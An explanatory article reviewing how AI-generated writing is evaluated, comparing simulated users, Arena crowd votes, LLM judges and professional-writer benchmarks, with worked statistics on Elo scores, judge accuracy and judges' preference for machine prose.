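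### Can a model stand in for the requester?

Researchers mostly avoid this expense by simulating the requester or doing without one. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference on language technology and found only two that had run studies with real end users. Seventeen relied on LLM judges, and only ten of those had checked whether the judges were reliable.

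The MyScholarQA experiment used research reports instead of emails. MyScholarQA reads papers that a researcher picks, writes a profile of the researcher's interests, suggests ways to tailor a report to them, and then writes the report. In the simulated test, each user was a set of computer science papers with the same first author. An LLM judge that saw the user's profile preferred tailored suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But when five students tried an early version, they liked about 60% of the tailored suggestions and about 60% of the generic ones. The judge was matching suggestions to a profile, and a suggestion can match someone's interests without being useful for the question they asked.

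Balepur and colleagues then hired 21 computer science researchers who already used this kind of tool. Each brought three questions of their own to a 90-minute session, and they were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. The problems they reported with the rest included nine common types of error that the automatic measures had not detected. For instance, profiles sometimes applied something true of one paper to all of the researcher's work, and many suggestions were so narrow that the report would have left out useful material.

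Balepur and colleagues tested whether the judges had missed these errors only because nobody had told them what to look for. They gave four LLM judges a definition of each problem, six examples and the material that the users had seen, then asked whether the user had been satisfied. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that.

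This poor result doesn't mean the judges were guessing. A judge that was right 60% of the time about both liked and disliked outputs would predict users' preferences better than chance, but it would still score lower than one that always answered "liked". Some of the users' reasons also weren't in the text. One participant skipped complicated suggestions until they felt the tool "understood the basics".

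At $30 to $40 an hour, the participants' time cost about a dollar for each of the 1,044 judgements, excluding the researchers' time. Real users therefore seem more affordable than their absence from the literature suggests.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran an experiment with LLM-simulated participants and then repeated it with people. GPT-4o summarised short Wikipedia articles, and the participant edited each summary for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. Two of the three systems were designed to learn from these edits. One included up to five earlier summaries and their edited versions in its prompt, while the other kept a running list of the participant's apparent preferences. If a system was learning, the participant should have had less to change over time.

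When GPT-4o simulated the participant, both learning systems outperformed the system that didn't learn after one edited summary, then stopped improving. When 30 people did the editing, the system with examples in its prompt showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The system with the list did improve, but it had only eight users, all of whom seem to have edited mainly by deleting sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded from the human results that learning from edits brought no benefit, which contradicts the simulation.

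GPT-4o was probably too easy to learn from, because its edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for the human versions. When GPT-4o wasn't first asked whether a summary needed editing, it rewrote summaries that already suited the audience. A simulated user like this can make a personalisation method look much better than it is.

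The human half of the study has problems too. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of those 16 may have been bored, but others may have thought the summary was fine. Less strict exclusions led to similar conclusions. The participants were also editing for an imaginary audience, so they had little reason to try hard. The main measure of success was how little they changed a summary's meaning. It was a poor guide to satisfaction, with a correlation of only 0.37 with their ratings of how well the summary suited the audience.

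The study is therefore good evidence that simulated and real participants can lead to opposite conclusions, but weak evidence about which conclusion was right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might simulate a tired human editor more accurately. But no model can take into account information it hasn't been given, such as the fact that two roommates aren't close.

### A crowd of volunteers

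Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects far more votes than a lab study could. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models, and votes for one or calls it a tie. One collection of these votes, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, covers 128,287 prompts, almost all of which went to only one pair of models. Arena also publishes a creative writing ranking that counts only votes on creative writing prompts.

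In a sense, Arena's voters are requesters, because each of them votes on answers to their own prompt. If someone needs a letter to their landlord, their vote is direct evidence of satisfaction. But Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, describes the site's users as "model enthusiasts". An enthusiast may ask for the same letter without needing it, and Arena gives both votes the same weight.

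Rankings like this usually report Elo scores, which come from chess. The gap between two scores gives the expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 means that each model should win half the time, a gap of 100 gives the leader 64% of the wins, and a gap of 400 gives it 91%. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one Bradley-Terry point equal to about 174 Elo points. In chess, a player's score changes after every game. A leaderboard can instead calculate all the scores at once, by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

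Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, argues that Arena's users often spend only a few seconds on a vote and so reward confident prose and polished formatting. It describes stories in which a character sits in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that a hurried voter would miss. The argument is plausible, but Surge supports it with examples rather than data on how long people take to vote.

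The essayist Gwern argues that ordinary readers prefer poems by preference-tuned models because those models have narrowed to a familiar style, and that developers who chase Arena scores flatten their models' writing further. But if most readers like familiar poems, they should rank high in a ranking of what most readers like. The mistake is to treat that ranking as a measure of what a skilled reader would call good.

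Developers can also tune a model for these voters. In a podcast interview that Willison quoted in May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released version of Llama ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it this way. Arena relies on unpaid volunteers, but it has little control over who they are, how carefully they read, or which developers have studied their tastes.

### Grading by language models

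EQ-Bench's creative writing benchmark uses a language model as the judge. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model tested answers 32 prompts three times. The judge marks these 96 texts against a rubric and also compares them in pairs with other models' texts to produce an Elo score. EQ-Bench's separate test of emotional intelligence calculates its score by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's choices. An EQ-Bench Elo score can therefore look just like one from Arena, even though no person has compared the texts behind it.

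Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark uses several judges. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models then answered 16 questions about each story, some about craft and others about how well it used the elements, for a total of 56,000 answers per model on the leaderboard.

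No human panel would agree to this much grading, and models are well suited to checking 500 times whether a story includes its assigned object. Using seven graders also reduces the effect of any one grader's quirks, but not of quirks they all share. If all seven give ornate prose one mark more than a skilled reader would, their average will be one mark too high, and adding stories will make that average more precise without correcting the error. The task also tests a skill that very few emails or articles call for, which is fitting ten elements into 450 words, or about 45 words for each.

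Mazur has since dropped the absolute marks. Language models now compare two stories at a time, and a statistical model similar to Elo turns their choices into ratings centred on zero. Because of this change, Epoch AI, which combines benchmarks into an index of overall capability, has kept its copy at the August 2025 results. Like win rates, the new ratings depend on which models are compared, so mixing them with the old marks could make a model's writing look worse when its competition had only become stronger.

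### Professional writers

Surge AI's alternative is Hemingway-bench, for which screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons. They judged each pair of responses overall and on eight qualities, including coherence, humour and how well a response met needs that the prompt only implied. The prompts include emails to landlords, bedtime stories and 1950s Beat poetry. Arena collects far more comparisons, but Surge says that its judges take hours over decisions that other voters make in seconds.

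Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranked 35 models before the release of GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1118, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1069. If these are standard Elo scores, writers would prefer Fable 5's text to Gemini 3.6 Flash's 56% of the time. The order below first place is uncertain because the interval around Gemini 3.6 Flash's score overlaps the intervals of the next 12 models.

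The writers and Mazur's panel of models rank some systems very differently. In Mazur's ranking from April 2026, GPT-5.4, run with two different amounts of reasoning, took the top two of 23 places, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came 15th. On Hemingway-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro is third and GPT-5.4 is joint 26th. The prompts and model settings also differ, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole reversal.

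Surge AI makes the stronger claim that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", when picking at random would give 50%. The wording suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results, and the main text of Surge's post doesn't say how many pairs that figure covers. With 100 pairs, a judge that tossed a coin would score 43% or lower about one time in ten. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that automatic grading fails, because it supplies human raters. Microsoft AI, for example, used them for blind tests of a new model on 1,276 tasks.

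Surge's main example is still convincing. A user asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. One response came from Kimi K2 Instruct, which was second on EQ-Bench when Surge wrote its post and is 33rd on Hemingway-bench. It begins by comparing time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past", then describes the roses on a housecoat as "faded to the color of old guilt". One of Surge's writers counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and thought the effect was close to parody. The story also continues long past college, covering a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. The competing story, by Gemini 3 Flash, opens with a car full of "towels and advice I didn't ask for". All the writers who judged the pair preferred Gemini's story.

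EQ-Bench's grader strongly favoured Kimi's story on seven of the nine criteria that Surge lists, including coherence. It favoured Gemini's story, less strongly, on the other two, which were avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload". So the grader detected the overwriting, but this counted too little against the other criteria.

Even here, the user, who said that they loved Brown's style, might reasonably have disagreed with the writers and picked Kimi's overwritten story. The writer who complained about its metaphors conceded that it captured Brown's Southern voice and feminist commentary fairly well, though Gemini's did better at offering life lessons. Kimi's story also features romances between women and mentions *Rubyfruit Jungle*, Brown's best-known novel, while Gemini's does neither.

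The difference between writer and requester is clearer in another of Surge's examples. A woman wanted a text message telling the father of her children that she was leaving. Her prompt called him an "incompetent loser" and compared him unfavourably with his friend Mark. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote a letter with headings and numbered reasons. It promised him plenty of time with the children, even though she was leaving them with him. GPT-5.2 Chat won with four short paragraphs that left out the insults and any mention of Mark.

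The professional judge praised GPT-5.2 Chat's message for being firm and honest without insulting him. That is probably good advice, but the woman may have wanted him to hear some of what it left out. Only she could say whether she would have sent the polite version.

### What a single ranking hides

Suppose that 60% of readers always prefer plain prose, 40% always prefer ornate prose, and all of them vote between a model that writes plainly and one that writes ornately. The plain model wins 60% of the votes, which puts it about 70 Elo points ahead (400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4)). If everyone then uses the higher-rated model, 40% of readers get the one they like less.

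The same 70 points could come from a crowd with no fixed tastes, in which every reader picks the plain model's text 60% of the time because it is more often the better of the two. The top model would then be the right choice for everybody. The overall win rate is 60% in both cases, but an evaluator could distinguish them by having each reader judge two different pairs of texts. Readers with fixed tastes would choose the same model both times, while readers without them would do so 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

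The lead also depends on who votes. If 45% of the readers preferred plain prose and 55% preferred ornate prose, the ornate model would finish 35 points ahead, even though both models wrote the same texts as before.

With three styles, the scores can even show a tie where every reader has a clear favourite. Imagine three equal groups of readers with these orders of preference:

- plain, ornate, chatty
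- ornate, chatty, plain
- chatty, plain, ornate

Two-thirds of the readers prefer plain writing to ornate, two-thirds prefer ornate to chatty, and two-thirds prefer chatty to plain. Each style's model wins half of its comparisons overall, so all three models get the same Elo score.

Readers disagree a great deal about writing, even when they are experienced. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers, including English teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 essays by first-year college students into nine grades. The readers were given no criteria. About a third of the essays received every grade from 1 to 9, and 94% received at least seven different grades. The disagreement was partly systematic, because the readers fell into five groups with different priorities. One group cared most about ideas, for example,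 and another about mechanics such as spelling and punctuation.

Shared criteria can reduce this disagreement. Even after eight hours of training, the readers for WritingPreferenceBench differed on some pairs, and Ying and colleagues needed a rule for those pairs. But whoever writes the criteria decides how much ideas should count relative to punctuation, so the readers' agreement partly reflects that person's taste.

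Some disagreement remains in Surge's results too. Fable 5 is 118 Elo points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 20th on Hemingway-bench, but professional writers would still prefer DeepSeek's text about one time in three. In some of those cases Fable 5 will have written a weak response, and in others the judge will have liked DeepSeek's style more, but the score doesn't separate the two.

An overall score also averages over different kinds of writing. Surge's judges found GPT-5.2, used through its API, excellent at professional emails and marketing copy but weaker at creative work, and it ranks 30th of the 35 models overall. Someone who only wants help with work emails could rule it out because its weaker creative writing lowered its score. Surge could fix this by using its existing comparisons to publish separate scores for each kind of task. Separate scores for each kind of reader would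 take more work, because an evaluator would need several votes from the same person to learn what that person likes.

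## How often do automatic judges agree with human readers?

Researchers check an automatic judge by having it pick the better text in pairs that readers have already compared. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it matches the readers' choice. Picking at random would give 50%, so a judge with 70% accuracy does only as well as one that always matches the readers' choice in 40% of the pairs and picks at random in the other 60%.

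Quality, unlike authorship, is a matter of judgment, so the "correct" answer is the text that some group of readers preferred. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on who those readers were, how they expressed a preference and which pairs the researchers kept. Preferences came from hired, trained readers in one large benchmark, from Reddit votes in another, and largely from professional writers in a third.

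### Pairs scored by trained readers

To build WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues collected responses from 20 models to creative prompts in 51 categories, ranging from eulogies to fan fiction. They removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt, so that a judge could not score well just by spotting mistakes. Trained readers scored the rest from 0 to 3, which produced 1,200 pairs of English responses and 600 pairs of Chinese ones.

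Only four of the 11 readers scored the English texts. However many English pairs there are, they record the taste of four people.

The texts in a pair also tend to differ widely in quality. The winning English texts averaged 2.91 out of 3 and the losing ones 1.60. So nearly every winner got the top mark, which the guidelines describe as suitable for publication, and the typical loser was predictable or formulaic.

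Matching the texts for length worked less well. English winners averaged 1,450 words and losers 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that always picked the longer text might therefore score above 50%, and its score would be a useful baseline for the other judges.

Ordinary reward models, which give only a score, averaged 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from chance. But one of the four models, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too high to be luck. Another, AceMath, was built to mark maths solutions, so its inability to rank poems is unsurprising. Its English scores also match Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight broad genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both AceMath and Skywork-Gemma raises the average only to about 55%, which is still close to chance.

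The headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs only. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of this type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The three models average about 65% across both languages.

Fourteen prompted LLM judges agreed with human readers 53.9% of the time on average. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, with 68.7% in English, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. Over 600 Chinese pairs, 42.0% is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. It suggests that o3 applied fairly consistent criteria that the Chinese readers didn't share.

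Twelve of the 14 prompted judges did better in English than in Chinese, usually by a few points. This is weak evidence that they judge English writing better, because the Chinese pairs had different prompts and readers.

### How much of a score is luck?

Ying and colleagues emphasize differences between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8%. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so the test seems to have contained just 11 pairs of poems, which would mean AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma got nine. Random guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about one time in 15, and the results include over 300 genre scores.

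Some of the differences are probably real. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance even with only about 25 pairs of each. Thirteen of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on the scripts, so they seem to favor similar qualities in scripts that the human readers did not. An evaluator who needs a judge for one genre should test it on that genre with many more than 25 pairs.

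The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% has a margin of error of 27 points either way with 11 pairs and 2.6 points with 1,200. This margin accounts only for chance in which pairs the test contains. It does not account for the possibility that four other readers would have chosen different winners.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench for a broader test called LongJudgeBench and gave them to seven models, most of them newer than the original judges. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi K2.6 55.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%.

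A judge that scored 70% on these pairs would have a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 263), or 5.5 points. For scores below 64%, the margin is about 6 points. GPT-5.2's result is therefore consistent with guessing, and there is little basis for ranking GLM-5.1 above Kimi K2.6. The calculation uses 263 pairs, not 526 verdicts, because Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which added no new texts.

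The newer judges did no better than the best of the older ones. Better models than any of these are now available, so the scores are more useful as a measure of how hard the pairs are than of how well today's best judge would do.

Swapping the order of the texts changed many of the verdicts. Kimi K2.6 picked the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, on 10.6% of pairs. The figure was 46.0% for GPT-5.2, 62.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.7% for GPT-4o mini. A judge that contradicts itself is right in one order and wrong in the other, so these pairs pull its accuracy towards 50%. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash never called a tie, it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict held:

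0.62 × 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.72 = 0.584

The same calculation gives only 57% for Kimi K2.6 and 55% for GPT-5.2. So a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate, and a DeepSeek-V4-Flash verdict that stays the same after the swap may be more reliable than one from Kimi K2.6. However, the 72% comes from about 100 pairs, and an evaluator who kept only those verdicts would have no verdict for most of the texts.

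### Pairs decided by Reddit votes

Hiring readers limits the size of a benchmark. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and other users vote for the ones they like. It has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 onwards for testing, and 43,827 older pairs for training reward models.

Raw vote counts would have made poor labels because stories posted earlier have longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes, with a difference of at least 25%, and both stories had at least 10 votes. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they trained a small reward model on over a million pairs without this last step, it strongly preferred the longer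 story in most cases.

The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. Other large models scored about 70%, and small open-weight ones scored 58% to 60%. Reward models trained on the older Reddit pairs reached 78%. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error would be just under 2 points if the pairs were independent. Some stories appear in several pairs, so the margin is a little wider, but the trained models' 5-point lead is still unlikely to be due to chance. A more recent reward model, described in *UniCreative* (2026), scored 80.7% on what appears to be the same test.

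It is less clear that the 73% figure measures judgement of writing. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts on each family of models and kept the most accurate. Three of the six prompts they list told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A model could do that partly from patterns in what Reddit users upvote.

Votes depend on more than quality. Fein and colleagues mention social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. An earlier version of their paper, *LitBench* (2025), also cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found many winners had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. These features suit a short story that people read while scrolling, but would be less suitable in a eulogy.

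Fein and colleagues also trained a simple model to find out what voters reward. It used 32 automatically discovered features of the stories and predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Detailed inner thoughts and witty dialogue helped a story, while long explanations of an invented world hurt it. The researchers see this as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality, and some of it is, but the largest effect they list is a penalty for sustained first-person narration, which seems to reflect only this forum's taste.

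In the most demanding check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 paid readers compared the stories that the best reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Each pair had 10 to 13 readers. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. The earlier version reports 57% for the higher-scoring story and 41% for the other, and adds that the best prompted judge did no better than chance.

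Individual readers agreed with the reward model only 56.4% of the time, which is disappointing for a model that scored 78% on Reddit stories, especially as the comparison was between the best of 64 and the worst. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because each Reddit label combines many votes. If every reader had a 56.4% chance of siding with the reward model on every pair, the majority of 11 readers would side with it about 67% of the time. So the reward model probably learned something that applies to machine-written stories, but much less than its test score suggests.

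### Pairs from professional writers and editors

Professional edits are another source of labels. An edited paragraph should be better than its draft, and the two differ mostly in prose rather than content. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They tested the models on the Writing Quality benchmark, which they assembled from five existing collections.

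The table shows accuracy on each collection. The detector is Pangram, a commercial program for recognising machine text. The last column shows results for the Reddit-trained reward model, which Fein and colleagues tested separately. The bottom row is the plain average of the five collections.

| Texts compared | Who chose the winner | GPT-4o | o3 | Detector | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit |
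|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fiction and machine imitations | Nobody: the human text wins | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| New Yorker stories and machine versions | Three experts | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | Three professional writers | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Well-known authors and student imitators | Nobody: the author wins | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% | 66.8% |
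| Answers from two chatbots | Visitors to Arena | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| Average | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% | 53.1% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models barely beat guessing, which fits o1's overall score of 51.7%. GPT-4o did far worse than guessing, picking the machine imitation over the published author more than nine times out of ten. Evaluators need to know why this happens, because a consistent preference for machine prose distorts a ranking more than random errors do.

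In two of the collections, nobody compared the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues instead assumed that a paragraph by an award-winning author is better than one by a machine or a student. This is usually reasonable, but a good student's paragraph must sometimes be better, and the benchmark then marks a judge wrong for choosing it. The benchmark's 4,729 judgements include most pairs twice, once in each order. There are 3,344 different pairs, and 710 of them have an assumed winner.

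The trained model's average of 74.3% also calls for some caution. It scored 99.8% on the imitations of published fiction, where a judge can win just by recognising machine text, as the detector's perfect score shows. Without that collection, its average falls to 68%. Weighting every judgement equally, instead of every collection, gives 70%. The model scored 51.0% on the Arena votes, so what it learned from editors did not help it predict the choices of visitors to a chatbot site.

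The Reddit-trained model did no better. It was close to chance on four of the five collections, even though it was trained on the most human preferences. Both reward models learned to match the preferences of the kind of people who labeled their training data, on the kind of text those people read.

Newer models agree with the Arena votes more often. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.2% for a reward model trained on many kinds of preference data. The same model scored 69.6% on the Reddit pairs, compared with 78% for a model trained only for that task.

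Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested their reward model with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts, and versions of these models fine-tuned on professional edits produced 20 revisions of each. The researchers discarded any revision that the reward model scored below its draft. Three writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. The reward model and the writers agreed on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the model's scores for the two texts differed by more than 1 point on a 10-point scale.

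The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. A rank of 1.58 out of three means that the top-scoring revision won about 71% of its comparisons. It beat the draft partly because of the models' revisions, but the same models wrote the random revision, so the reward model's choice also helped. These rankings are better evidence than the 74.3% because the writers read the texts, all of which were machine-written.

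A further experiment is much less convincing. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the reward model with 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by published creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave other passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. They conclude that language models write poorly unless given detailed content to work from. But all the purely human prose in the training data had high scores and the rest began as machine text, so the reward model could have simply learned to reward human writing.

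### Does writing out reasoning make a judge more accurate?

Ying and colleagues suggest that a judge of subjective writing may need to reason before it chooses. Their best evidence is RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 81.8%, but their other results count against this idea. A second RM-R1 model of the same size also writes out its reasoning and scored 25 points lower in English. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 62.5%, no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason before choosing. Among the prompted judges, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08).

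These comparisons involve models that differ in many ways. Fein and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training reward models on the Reddit pairs with and without written reasoning. Accuracy was 72% with reasoning and 78% without. This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because the models learned it from explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. They may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences too.

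Explanations improved accuracy in experiments by Chakrabarty and colleagues. A Llama model trained only to choose between paragraphs scored 57.6% on the Writing Quality benchmark. Training it to give reasons as well raised this to 67.3%. A third version, which was trained with the reasons but didn't write any when tested, scored 70.2%. The benefit therefore seems to come from training with explanations rather than from producing them. However, the most accurate model was a much smaller one trained without explanations.

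Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 263 pairs was 61.6% with reasoning mode off and 63.9% with it on. The difference is about six pairs, too few to show that reasoning mode helps.

The content of a judge's reasoning may matter more than its presence. Li and colleagues trained two reward models that wrote out their reasoning. They trained one only to choose the right text, and the other also to make the points that a human critic would make. The second was more accurate on the Reddit pairs (69.6% against 66.7%) and on the Arena votes (65.2% against 61.9%). So reasoning can be part of a good judge, but none of these results shows that it explains the 81.8%.

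### How judging writing compares with other tasks

LLM judges are much more accurate when they can check a text against a correct answer, which isn't possible for a short story. LongJudgeBench includes long solutions whose final answer is either right or wrong. With a plain prompt, judges assessed these correctly 55% of the time on average. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct answer, the average rose to 82%.

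Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found a similar contrast in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the texts in the same order as the readers and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.82 for steps in maths solutions, but only 0.22 and 0.26 for two sets of conversational replies. Of the qualities they compared across models, engagingness is probably the closest to what makes an essay worth reading, and its correlations were consistently low.

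All 11 judges in JUDGE-BENCH agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative. If they're right, a judge would look better when checked against crowd workers than against editors.

An automatic judge can agree with people more often on one question about a text than on another. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), an LLM judge compared 30 pairs of stories that people had also compared. It agreed with them about which story followed the instructions better on 63.3% of pairs, and about which was better written on 40.0%. Both the judge and the people could call a tie, so chance agreement isn't 50%, and 40.0% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

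Those percentages correspond to 19 and 12 pairs out of 30, each with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The difference fits the pattern in JUDGE-BENCH but would be weak evidence on its own. Thirty pairs are enough to detect a very bad judge but too few to distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

### What happens when the readers disagree?

No judge can reach 100% if the labels depend partly on which readers happened to be available. Suppose that in every pair 70% of all possible readers prefer one text, and that a perfect judge always picks that text. If a single reader supplies each label, the judge will be right only 70% of the time. With the majority of three readers it does better:

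0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Now suppose the researchers keep only the pairs on which all three readers agree. The judge's accuracy becomes

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.927

The judge, the readers and the kind of text are the same in all three cases, but the best possible score is 70%, 78% or 93%. An accuracy of 73% could therefore be close to the best possible score on one benchmark and mediocre on another.

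WritingPreferenceBench's requirement that two of three readers agree is weaker than it sounds. If three people must each choose between two texts, at least two will always agree. The rule can exclude a pair only because readers scored the texts and could give both the same score. The requirement that the scores differ by at least one point probably removed more close pairs.

Removing close pairs from a benchmark makes the test easier than the work a judge has to do afterwards. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of 400 pairs with a clear winner and 52% of 600 close pairs. Its accuracy would be 80% on a benchmark that kept only the clear pairs, but about 63% on all 1,000. An evaluator comparing two good models will mostly have close pairs, because both models write competent emails.

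The professional writers' rankings show this effect. When the reward model's scores for two texts differed by half a point or less, a writer had only a 55% chance of preferring the text with the higher score. When they differed by more than 3 points, the chance was 80%. A single accuracy figure combines these cases, so it depends on the proportion of each that the researchers chose.

How often one reader agrees with the others is a useful comparison for an automatic judge, though a judge can exceed it. In JUDGE-BENCH, individual readers' ratings of machine-written recipes correlated at 0.65 with the group's combined ratings, while GPT-4o's correlated at 0.78. A judge with average taste can predict the group's average better than most of its members do. On the conversational replies, individual readers' correlations were 0.61 and 0.56, more than twice GPT-4o's, so disagreement between people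 doesn't explain GPT-4o's poor results there.

Writing experts agree with each other only moderately. *HoWToBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.56 between human experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they were choosing between two equally common answers, they would agree 78% of the time at that kappa. The study's LLM judges correlated with each other above 0.5, which may partly reflect shared quirks.

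Even a judge that always agreed with the majority could be poor at predicting one person's preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena voters. On average, these rankings correlated at only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Calculating the individual rankings a different way gave 0.43, so much of the apparent disagreement may be noise from having few votes per person. That correlation is still low enough that someone choosing a model to write their emails should try a few on their own emails first.

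## Why do automatic judges often prefer machine prose to human prose?

An LLM judge may favour machine prose because the judge is biased or because the prose is better. The verdicts alone can't show which, so an evaluator also needs human ratings of the same texts. On the Writing Quality benchmark, for example, GPT-4o strongly preferred machine imitations to the work of published authors. This looks like bias, but no reader had compared those texts.

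Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs of essays, one by a person and one by a model, and picks the model's essay in 80 pairs. If experts pick the model's essay in only 40 of the same pairs, the judge disagrees with them on at least 40. Random mistakes can't explain this, because they would move the judge's total from 40 towards 50, not up to 80. If the experts instead pick the model's essay in 75 pairs, the excess is only 5, which may be chance, and most of the judge's preference reflects a difference that experts see too. The judge could still be choosing badly on individual pairs, since with totals of 80 and 75 the judge and experts could agree on as few as 55 pairs or as many as 95.

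Some real results resemble the 40% case. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that models choosing between two descriptions of the same product mostly picked the model-written one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the 2025 published version of that study. Five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

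How much more an automatic judge favors machine prose than people do depends on which people supply the ratings. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), MFA-trained readers preferred people's imitations of literary authors to those of prompted models, but college-educated general readers picked the models' imitations as better written 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. A judge that picked the models' passages 60% of the time would look badly biased compared with the MFA-trained readers but about right compared with the general readers.

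Machine text can also be better for its purpose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific texts after a language model had revised them, especially for clarity. An automatic judge with the same preference would not be making a mistake.

### Stories that readers found about equally good

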